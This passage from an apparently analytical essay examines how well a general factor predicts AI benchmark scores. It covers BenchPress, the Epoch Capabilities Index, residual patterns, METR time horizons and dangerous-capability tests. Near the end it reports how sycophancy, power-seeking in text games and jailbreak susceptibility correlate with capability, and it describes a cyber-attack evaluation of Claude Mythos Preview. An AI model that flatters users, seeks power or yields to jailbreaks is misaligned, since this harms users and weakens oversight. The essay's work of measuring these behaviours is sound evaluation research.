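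The errors of 3.93 and 4.6 come from different tests, so they don't show that five scores predict better than the fifteen or so that a typical model kept in the earlier test. The probe test hides only one model's scores at a time, so BenchPress has more data on the other models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate for other data.

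They also count the probe scores as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had scores on all five probes, that would be 420 perfect predictions among 2,604, or 16%. The reported median would then be about the 40th percentile of the errors on benchmarks that the monitor had not run. Some models lack some of these scores, so the real effect is smaller, but including the probes always makes the result look better.

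None of the five best probes requires a model to complete a long task with tools. The procedure favors benchmarks that help predict as many published scores as possible, rather than those that are hardest to predict.

### Newly released models

People who monitor AI capabilities mostly need predictions for models released after the table was built. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this with 27 models released between January and November 2025. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on older models, gave it a few randomly chosen scores from the new model, and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

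The last figure is a misleading measure of how well BenchPress predicts tests that nobody has run. Here too, revealed scores count as errors of zero, and after ten scores are revealed, these zeros can be a large share of the total. The table shows how much this matters for five of the models.

| Model | Published scores | Error after 1 | Error after 5 | Error after 10 | Share revealed after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
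| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 13% |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 published scores. If ten of the errors are zero by definition, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones. In that case, 0.5 points is roughly the error of the best prediction for this model, not a typical one. Half of the 27 models have 34 scores or fewer. For a model with 34, the reported error after ten scores would be at about the 29th percentile of the real errors.

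The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative, because few of their errors are zero by definition. With ten scores revealed, their errors are 4.2 and 5.7 points, about twice the headline figure. The improvement from one score to five is more convincing, since five revealed scores are a much smaller share of the total. A few scores help BenchPress predict a new model's other scores, but the published medians probably overstate the gain from going from five scores to ten.

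### When predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the causes of large errors in two ways. For fixed properties, such as how widely scores vary on a benchmark, they checked whether the property went together with larger errors. For the amount of data, they deleted some of it and measured the change. Three properties of benchmarks mattered on both of their error measures:

- Predictions are worse when models' scores on the benchmark vary widely.
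- They are worse when few models have taken the benchmark.
- They are worse without a strongly correlated neighbor, meaning another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85.

Errors vary even more between models, and are about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable. A model is harder to predict if it has few scores or no other model has a similar profile of scores. Predictions for the newest third of the models were also worse when BenchPress trained on the oldest third instead of the middle third. Errors were larger for weaker models and those without reasoning training, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone mainly monitoring the strongest systems.

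In a test on 43 benchmarks, deleting all the other benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference to how well BenchPress predicted a benchmark's scores. This suggests that BenchPress can predict a mathematics score without other mathematics scores, which supports skipping whole domains. But the test measured the typical change, so it could have missed a few benchmarks that became much harder to predict. The categories are also broad. None is devoted to cybersecurity or dangerous biology, and CyberGym shares its category with web searching and customer service tasks.

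#### How common strong neighbors are

Almost every benchmark seems to correlate strongly with at least one other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median correlation of 0.97 between a benchmark and its best match, and 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could check had a correlation of at least 0.85 with their best match. However, they included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models scored on both.

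With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a correlation beyond ±0.97 about 0.6% of the time. But each benchmark has up to 131 possible partners, so if all those pairs were unrelated and had only five models in common, the best match would be beyond ±0.97 more often than not. Many real pairs have more models in common, so chance can't explain all the strong matches, but the median exaggerates how replaceable benchmarks are. The paper gives the example of a search test and a test of office work that correlate at 0.99 on just five models, all leading ones.

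One set of safety tests has a lower correlation with its closest neighbor than any other benchmark does. That neighbor is the programming test HumanEval, and the correlation is 0.62. ComplexFuncBench, an agent benchmark, has a correlation of 0.85 with its closest neighbor, but predicting its score from that neighbor still gives a median error of 11.4 points. Two benchmarks out of 133 are only a hint that safety and agent tests are harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report errors for individual benchmarks but do not publish averages for safety, cybersecurity or agent tests. Of the 49 benchmarks they assessed individually, 14 had a median error above 15% of the true score.

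### What the median hides

A median error of 4.6 points means that half of the errors are larger, but it doesn't show how much larger. If 51 of 100 predictions were off by 4.6 points and the other 49 by 40 points, the median error would still be 4.6, but the average would be about 22.

Prediction intervals give a better idea of the large misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate a risk for each prediction from how much other methods disagree about it and how much data supports it. They then scale the intervals so that they would have contained a chosen share of other hidden scores, such as 90%. The next table compares the typical distance from a prediction to either end of its interval with the distance expected if errors were normally distributed with the same median.

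| Share of scores the interval should contain | Reported interval | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±9.8 points | ±8.8 points |
| 90% | ±13.5 points | ±11.3 points |
| 95% | ±17.7 points | ±13.5 points |

About one prediction in twenty falls outside an interval that typically extends almost 18 points either way. Large misses are more common than the median would suggest if the errors were normally distributed.

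The risk estimate is useful for deciding which tests to run. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was only 1.8 points. But a low estimated risk usually requires that many models have been tested on the benchmark and that its scores correlate with those of other benchmarks. New tests of dangerous capabilities often meet neither condition.

A separate experiment measured the effect of limited data on 23 popular benchmarks. When BenchPress had only five models' scores on the target benchmark, its 80% intervals were typically 32 points wide. With 20 models' scores, they were 23 points wide. If five models have been scored on a new cybersecurity test and BenchPress predicts 30% for the next model, a 32-point interval runs from 14% to 46%, and the true score would fall outside it one time in five.

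The tests may also understate the errors for scores that were never published. Researchers can only test predictions against published scores, and developers decide which results to publish. If they tend to omit results that are unusually poor for the model, or that would cause alarm, the missing scores will be harder to predict than the published ones. The error figures also don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, although a monitor has far more reason to worry about underestimating a dangerous capability than about overestimating it.

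### Results on other data

Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their table on August 26, 2026, and reran their comparison of methods. After the same filtering, the table had 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores. BenchPress had a median error of 4.43 points, the lowest of all the methods. Much of the data and the whole procedure were unchanged, and the number of correction factors was still fixed at two. The update therefore supports the predictions but is not a new test of the rank.

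Two other tables provide a more independent check. They are built from outside collections of scores, one from HELM and the other from Every Eval Ever, a community repository of evaluation results.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | BenchPress error | Error when predicting the benchmark's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 83 | 207 | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 | 498 | 2.89 | 7.00 |

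The two errors are almost equal in points, but that doesn't show how much BenchPress improved on the simple method of predicting each benchmark's median. It cut that method's error by 59% on Every Eval Ever and by 30% on HELM, because the simple method already worked fairly well on HELM.

#### A model trained on artificial tables

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, tried a different method on an earlier version of the BenchPress data. They trained MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters, on over a million artificial tables. It fills in missing entries in real tables, from film ratings to economic statistics, without further training.

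Saha and colleagues compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge regression, a standard curve-fitting method, on language model scores after revealing the scores on 15 benchmarks. MatrixFormer explained more of the variance on the February 2026 BenchPress table and on a merged table, but less on tables built from MMLU and from MTEB, a collection of tests for systems that turn text into numerical representations.

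A network trained only on artificial tables could predict benchmark scores, which supports the view that the scores follow regular patterns. This does not confirm that there are two factors, because the artificial tables had ranks from 1 to 160 and MatrixFormer does not assume a particular rank.

#### Votes instead of scores

*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses votes by Chatbot Arena users. A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions, for example one each for models, subjects and languages. Each vote shows only which of two models did better in one setting, so the researchers have to infer the scores.

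Li and colleagues assume that a few factors determine all the scores, which lets votes on one subject improve the estimates for another. They aim to calculate reliable confidence intervals for quantities such as the gap between two models in coding. Because their method assumes that there are few factors, their results do not provide independent evidence for this, as held-out prediction does.

Their analysis shows that votes between evenly matched models are the most worth collecting, because the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. An even match gives 0.25, while a match that one model wins 95% of the time gives 0.0475, about a fifth as much. A leaderboard can therefore place a model imprecisely despite many votes if most of the model's opponents were much weaker.

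### Predictable does not mean unnecessary

Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark may still be worth running even if other benchmarks can predict its scores. The individual answers show where a model fails, which a predicted total cannot. An actual score that is higher than the other results suggest can also be a sign that the model saw the questions in training. Developers also use benchmarks to decide what to improve, so a test can influence future models even if its results are predictable today.

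The five benchmarks were the best predictors for one table of scores in May 2026, so the choice also needs regular revision. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend repeating the selection whenever the data change. They leave open whether later models will require a third factor.

Predictions also depend on other people continuing to run the benchmarks. If every developer skipped the benchmarks that BenchPress predicts well, they would gain no scores from new models. BenchPress would then have to rely on increasingly old scores, which was one of the conditions that increased its errors.

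## What remains after the general factor is removed?

A few factors predict most scores to within several points, but some errors are much larger. In a table from Epoch AI, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Falcon-40B have almost the same general score, 104.2 and 104.4. The first is a small programming model from Alibaba, and the second is a general-purpose model more than 25 times its size. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model scores 66% and the large one 25%.

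GSM8K has more than a thousand questions, so luck can't explain that gap. Qwen2.5-Coder may really be better at arithmetic than its general score suggests. Its developer may have prepared it for this kind of question, or the questions may have been in its training data. Anyone monitoring capabilities needs to know which explanations are true, because a general score misses a real strength in one domain, while a contaminated test causes a false alarm.

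### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The general score in that table is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to compare models that have not taken the same tests. It uses one equation:

predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Owen used for compute. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Exam designers apply the same equation to single questions, under the name item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks.

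The slope sets how quickly scores rise around the halfway point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

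Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. Shifting or stretching the scale would not change any prediction, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and a separate noise level for each benchmark. The noise is everything the curve misses, so if Claude models are truly better at coding than expected from their general level, the fit counts that as noise in the coding benchmarks. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* uses the same scatter to work out how precisely a model's ECI can be estimated from one benchmark score. Where the expected score is 50%, an extra ECI point raises it by α/4, or about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. With a scatter of 10 percentage points on both, one score would place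 a model to within about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. On average, the equation explained 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. This left an average of 19% to 29% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark unexplained.

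### Where residuals come from

Part of every residual is sampling noise. If a model would answer half of all possible questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points on a 30-question test and 2 on a 500-question test. Repeating the run averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but only adding questions reduces the error that comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

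Differences in test set-up can change scores much more. In Epoch's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on a mock mathematics competition without extended reasoning and 78% with a large reasoning budget. The software around the model matters too. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 99% with a new adapter between model and test, as quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Repeat runs would not reveal either effect, because each set-up gives consistent results. Evaluators can check for them by running all the models with the same tools and limits. Epoch does this for the benchmarks it runs itself, but many of the scores in the ECI come from outside sources that use different software for different models.

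Contamination is another possible source. Epoch AI warns that training data may have included similar or even identical questions. If so, the advantage should disappear on new, unpublished questions of the same kind.

Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect, which would also include training for a popular test and publishing only good results. They compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published scores with ten on which no leading developer had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. The test would also miss any preparation that helped every model equally, because the fit would rate those benchmarks as easier and leave the estimated capabilities unchanged.

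A developer's models also share habits, such as how long they reason, how they use tools and whether they guess when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers would therefore show a much bigger improvement than one that counts only correct answers. Such habits can persist for several generations and affect many subjects, so an analyst can easily mistake them for ability.

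Domain-specific ability remains after the general factor is removed. It should raise a model's results on every test of the domain, including tests that use different formats and software, and should not affect its results in unrelated subjects.

| Source of the residual | Where it appears | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Single scores, with no pattern | Repeat the run and add questions |
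| Test set-up | Scores obtained with the same software or reasoning budget | Run all models under the same conditions |
| Contamination | Benchmarks with public questions | Use new, unpublished questions of the same kind |
| Developer style | One developer's models, often in several domains | Change the answer format or scoring rule |
| Domain-specific ability | All tests of one domain | Add tests of the domain that work differently |

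A pattern that recurs in successive generations of a developer's models is unlikely to be sampling noise. If noise alone determined whether each model scored above or below its predicted coding score, five in a row would score above it about 3% of the time. A recurring pattern doesn't necessarily reflect ability, though, because a benchmark whose format happens to suit one developer's models will suit its next model as well.

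#### Estimating the domain's share

With several benchmarks per domain, an analyst can estimate how much of the remaining variance is shared within the domain. Suppose the general factor leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in each of several mathematics benchmarks, and the residuals on any two of them correlate at 0.3. Then 0.3 × 20% = 6% of each benchmark's total variance is shared across the mathematics benchmarks but not explained by the general factor. The other 14% is noise or specific to one benchmark.

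A single residual would be a poor guide to mathematical ability in this case, since only 30% of its variance reflects that ability. Averaging the residuals from two benchmarks raises that share to 46%, and averaging four raises it to 63%. For k benchmarks whose residuals correlate at r, the share is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which analysts can use if they have the answers to individual questions. Each question loads on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark, and the factors are not allowed to correlate. The model shows how much information a benchmark adds beyond general ability. But because the specific factors belong to benchmarks rather than domains, the effect of an unusual answer format would count as a specific ability.

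Residual correlations also tend to be negative even when the residuals are pure noise. Krakauer removed the first principal component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that the benchmarks form two groups, with MMLU on its own. However, removing an average forces the residuals to add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, noise alone would give a mean correlation of −0.25. MMLU's correlations with MATH (−0.35) and GPQA (−0.15) lie on either side of that value. With 19 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.25, so these results are weak evidence for groups.

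### An index for one domain

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It therefore also calculates indices for single domains, using the method in its *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's capability C to best match the model's scores on that domain's benchmarks alone. The mathematics and software engineering indices use only benchmarks already in the general index, while a Cyber ECI adds others.

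Epoch gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. It scores like a typical model at 160 on mathematics but does less well on other tests. The calculation below uses two made-up mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | D | α | Expected at 155 | Expected at 160 | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.10 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| B | 165 | 0.15 | 18% | 32% | 30% |

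Benchmark A alone would give the model a C of 161.5, and benchmark B alone would give 159.4. The value of C with the smallest total squared error on both is about 160. This is closer to benchmark B's value because benchmark B's expected score changes faster with C in this range.

The five-point difference between the model's mathematics level (160) and its general index (155) understates how uneven the model is, because its mathematics scores also raised the index. If mathematics made up a fifth of the index, the model's level on everything else would be about 153.8 (0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 153.8 = 155), more than six points below its mathematics level.

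According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress. Five points is also close to the uncertainty in the index. The 90% interval for the general index is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini. Domain indices use fewer benchmarks, sometimes only two. Epoch estimates their uncertainty partly by resampling a model's results in the domain with replacement. When there are only two benchmarks, half of the resamples contain the same benchmark twice.

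#### Why these indices can't compare long-run progress

Epoch warns that its domain indices all rise at the general pace by construction. They therefore can't show that mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over several years, though they can show a one-off jump, or a family of models moving from below its general index to above it in a domain.

The reason is that the general fit gives a steeper slope to a benchmark whose scores rise faster. Suppose typical scores rise from 20% to 80% in one year on a mathematics benchmark and in two years on a coding benchmark, while the general index rises by 14 points a year. The fit will give the mathematics benchmark a slope of about 0.20 and the coding benchmark about 0.10. When Epoch recalculates C with those slopes, both domains gain 14 points a year. Mathematics has progressed twice as fast, but the difference appears in the slopes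 (α) and not in the index.

A one-off jump can fade for a similar reason. If one model leaps ahead in mathematics, its mathematics index rises above its general index. But if every later model keeps that gain and Epoch refits the curves, the mathematics benchmarks will start to look easier and the gap between the two indices will shrink.

### The Claude pattern

The best-documented residual pattern involves Anthropic's models and appears in Ho and colleagues' predictions for two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to recognize places in images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

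Burnham's principal component analysis for Epoch AI found the same pattern without starting from a particular developer. After the large general component, a parallel analysis with random data left one more component that was borderline significant. The remaining ones were about as large as noise would produce. These benchmarks have the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
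|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first read this component as skill at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague recognized it as a description of Claude. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini are both at the low end, although their general capabilities are far apart, so the component seems to separate models by developer rather than by general capability.

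The result warrants caution for two reasons besides its borderline significance. Burnham filled in missing scores with averages from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those will often be other Claude models, so a few real scores may have influenced the filled-in scores across the whole family. Many of the agent results also come from outside leaderboards that differ in the software they use.

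Domain indices allow another check, although they use much of the same data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's domain indices with its general index, requiring at least two benchmarks in each domain. In most generations, the software engineering index was above the general index, and it still was for the models of May 2026. The mathematics index was below the general index, but the gap may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap was within one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

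Claude's coding strength persists across generations, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. It also appears on several benchmarks, which makes a quirk of one test less likely. BenchPress's second factor, from a separately collected table, also puts coding at the opposite end from competition mathematics. We can't tell from these comparisons whether Claude is better at programming itself or at handling tools over a long session, because the software engineering benchmarks mostly require both.

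The pattern also appears outside Claude. In September 2026, Barry and Lee reported for Epoch AI that GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). Ranking the two models by general index would give the wrong order for software engineering, though the three-point lead could be due to chance.

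### Four axes instead of one

Epoch's domain indices depend on which domains Epoch chose. In late summer 2026, researchers outside Epoch published a Bayesian version of the ECI that instead infers the dimensions from the scores. It gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four loadings. The expected score depends on the sum of the model's abilities, weighted by the benchmark's loadings, minus the benchmark's difficulty, with an allowance for guessing. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another.

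The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most exclusively.

| Their label | Benchmarks that define the axis |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, and multiple-choice tests of hazardous chemistry and biology |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval |
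| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question-answering tests |

FrontierMath groups with science here, so mathematics has no separate axis. Software engineering groups with other long tasks. The clearest agreement with Burnham's component is that agent tasks are partly separate from everything else.

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did, by about 1,000 units on a measure of predictive accuracy (standard error 33). But the data also include nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can fit both patterns, so part of the gain comes from differences between humans and machines rather than among models.

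The data are also too sparse to determine the axes without further assumptions. Only 6% of the table has scores, and each test-taker's four abilities must be estimated from about six scores on average. Without further assumptions, repeated runs ended with two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. With three axes instead of four, the same assumptions still gave two competing solutions. In the final version, four of the ten runs found the same axes as the others but placed the human groups differently.

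One of the four axes, Legacy QA, is probably an effect of time. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them scored around 90%. Current models' positions on this axis therefore come from the analysis's assumptions rather than test results.

### Time horizons across domains

The ECI compares models with one another, so it can't show a weakness that they all share. If every model does poorly at operating a computer, the fit gives computer-use benchmarks a high difficulty and leaves no residual. Measuring such weaknesses requires an outside standard, such as the demand scales that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) applied to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

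METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, in addition to METR's own software and research tasks.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models by mid-2025 | Pace |
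|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Current models have much longer horizons, but the comparison between domains is still useful. Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a narrow weakness in perception may have held back models that could plan the task. In a follow-up note, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

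These gaps are compatible with a strong general factor. If each model's computer-use horizon were exactly one fiftieth of its programming horizon, the two would correlate perfectly. Differences in growth rate are a bigger problem for anyone relying on a general score. A horizon that doubles every three months, as METR found for a mock mathematics competition, grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half. Epoch's domain indices remove these long-run differences.

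The estimates are rough. For several benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how strongly success depends on task length. The method failed on video benchmarks because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Even on METR's own tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors this large could explain a twofold gap between domains, but not a 50-fold one. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

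### How much could be noise?

A sceptic can argue that most of this structure is too small to matter. In Burnham's analysis, only one component beyond the general one reached even borderline significance. When Zhang and colleagues used fine-tuning to prepare all models equally, nearly everything except one dimension disappeared.

The most direct evidence comes from individual questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If the models had subject-specific abilities, two questions from the same subject should still have correlated more strongly than two from different subjects after the general factor was removed. The difference was 0.016 standard deviations, practically zero. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of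 the answers.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor on a public leaderboard, then allowed extra correlations between pairs of benchmarks, one at a time, until the factor model fitted well. GPQA and MMLU-Pro remained correlated after the general factor was removed, which makes sense because both require specialist knowledge. But choosing pairs by how much they improve the fit will pick up some chance correlations. The factor scores had a reliability of 0.789, so about a fifth of their variance was error, and error in a language model's general score affects its residuals on all benchmarks.

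The sceptic is probably right about exam subjects, but known sources of noise seem too small to explain the residuals as a whole. The typical error in the fit by Ho and colleagues was 10 points. If sampling noise contributes 3 points and differences in set-up contribute 5, in line with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's figures, together they make √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 points, or about a third of the variance. The remaining two thirds, equivalent to an error of 8 points, would have to come from other sources, including real strengths but also contamination and curves of the wrong shape.

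*DEPART* (2026) tested models on the same benchmarks in many languages, so sampling noise should play a smaller part in its results. On language understanding, models' overall level accounted for 67% of the variance. On reasoning, the largest share of the variance, 46%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. These deviations were typically 12 points, compared with 6 points for differences in models' overall level. The deviations do not reflect ability alone, because a model that fails at a benchmark's answer format would score badly on it in every language.

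The result from Humanity's Last Exam is also narrow because it covers only exam questions, whereas the evidence for separate abilities comes mainly from contrasts between kinds of task, such as operating a computer and solving a mathematics problem. Haznitrama and colleagues regard the strong general factor in standard benchmarks partly as a shortcoming of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

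A simulation showed that the data from 29 models make separate subject abilities unlikely if they correlate at 0.8 or less, but can't rule out ones that correlate more strongly. At a correlation of 0.9, predicting a model's ability in one subject from its ability in another would still leave a typical error of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44 standard deviations.

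## Do dangerous capabilities follow the general factor?

The general factor explains most of the differences between models on exam questions, but less of the differences on long tasks with tools. Dangerous capabilities involve both kinds of task, since answering questions about hazardous biology is like taking an exam, while breaking into a computer network is a long task. Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge follow the general factor closely. The evidence on cyberattacks is harder to interpret, because new models tend to improve at attacks and at everything else together.

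### Hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability. The title refers to their suspicion that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They used the first principal component of models' scores on 12 standard benchmarks as a general capability score. It explained 78.3% of the variance for 27 base models and 70.8% for 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the chat models' results on each safety benchmark.

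One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Models that did better on ordinary tests tended to have more of this hazardous knowledge. WMDP's correlations with the general score were −0.88 for biology, −0.86 for cybersecurity and −0.81 for chemistry. They are negative only because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number means a safer model, and hazardous knowledge lowers the score.

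The hazardous-knowledge questions follow the general score about as closely as ordinary benchmarks do, even though they were not used to calculate it. A component that explains 70.8% of the variance has a typical correlation of √0.708, or 0.84, with the benchmarks it summarizes. The comparison is approximate because it compares rank correlations with ordinary ones.

These correlations still leave 23% of the variance unexplained for biology, 26% for cybersecurity and 34% for chemistry. A prediction of a model's result from its general score would typically be off by about half a standard deviation. The models also ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. The general score would probably predict less well among only the strongest models.

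All of these models are now old, but the more recent four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a similar result, with tests of hazardous chemistry and biology on the same axis as ordinary science questions.

#### How scoring affects the correlation

The way researchers score a test can determine whether it follows the general factor. Ren and colleagues found this with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. Another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. They explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

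Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

The calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), only because the second model answers more questions correctly.

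A multiple-choice test of hazardous biology may have a similar problem. Part of each score reflects skill at answering exam questions, which every model with a high general score has. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that knowledge of hazardous biology follows the general factor, but weaker evidence that the practical ability to make something dangerous does.

#### What models do with their knowledge

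The harm a model can do also depends on how it behaves. In the table below, a positive correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| What the test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge (three subjects) | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Repeating the user's preferred answer | 0.67 |
| Seeking power in text-based games | 0.46 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (three sets) | 0.28 to 0.43 |

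Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. With 26 models, a true correlation of zero could easily produce a measured correlation of 0.28 or 0.31. So a general score gives a good estimate of what a model knows about dangerous subjects, but a poor estimate of how easily someone could get it to share that knowledge.

Guessing which tests will follow general capability is also risky, because tests in the same category can differ. Researchers class both jailbreak tests and ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about what a text implies, as tests of robustness to attack. ANLI scores rose with general capability (correlation 0.82), whereas resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly. None of the tests measures how well a model persuades people, so the results are no evidence about whether persuasion follows the general factor.

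### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic limited access to selected organizations that would use it to secure software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The model is a good case for checking whether dangerous capabilities can diverge from general capability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity challenges and simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared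 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

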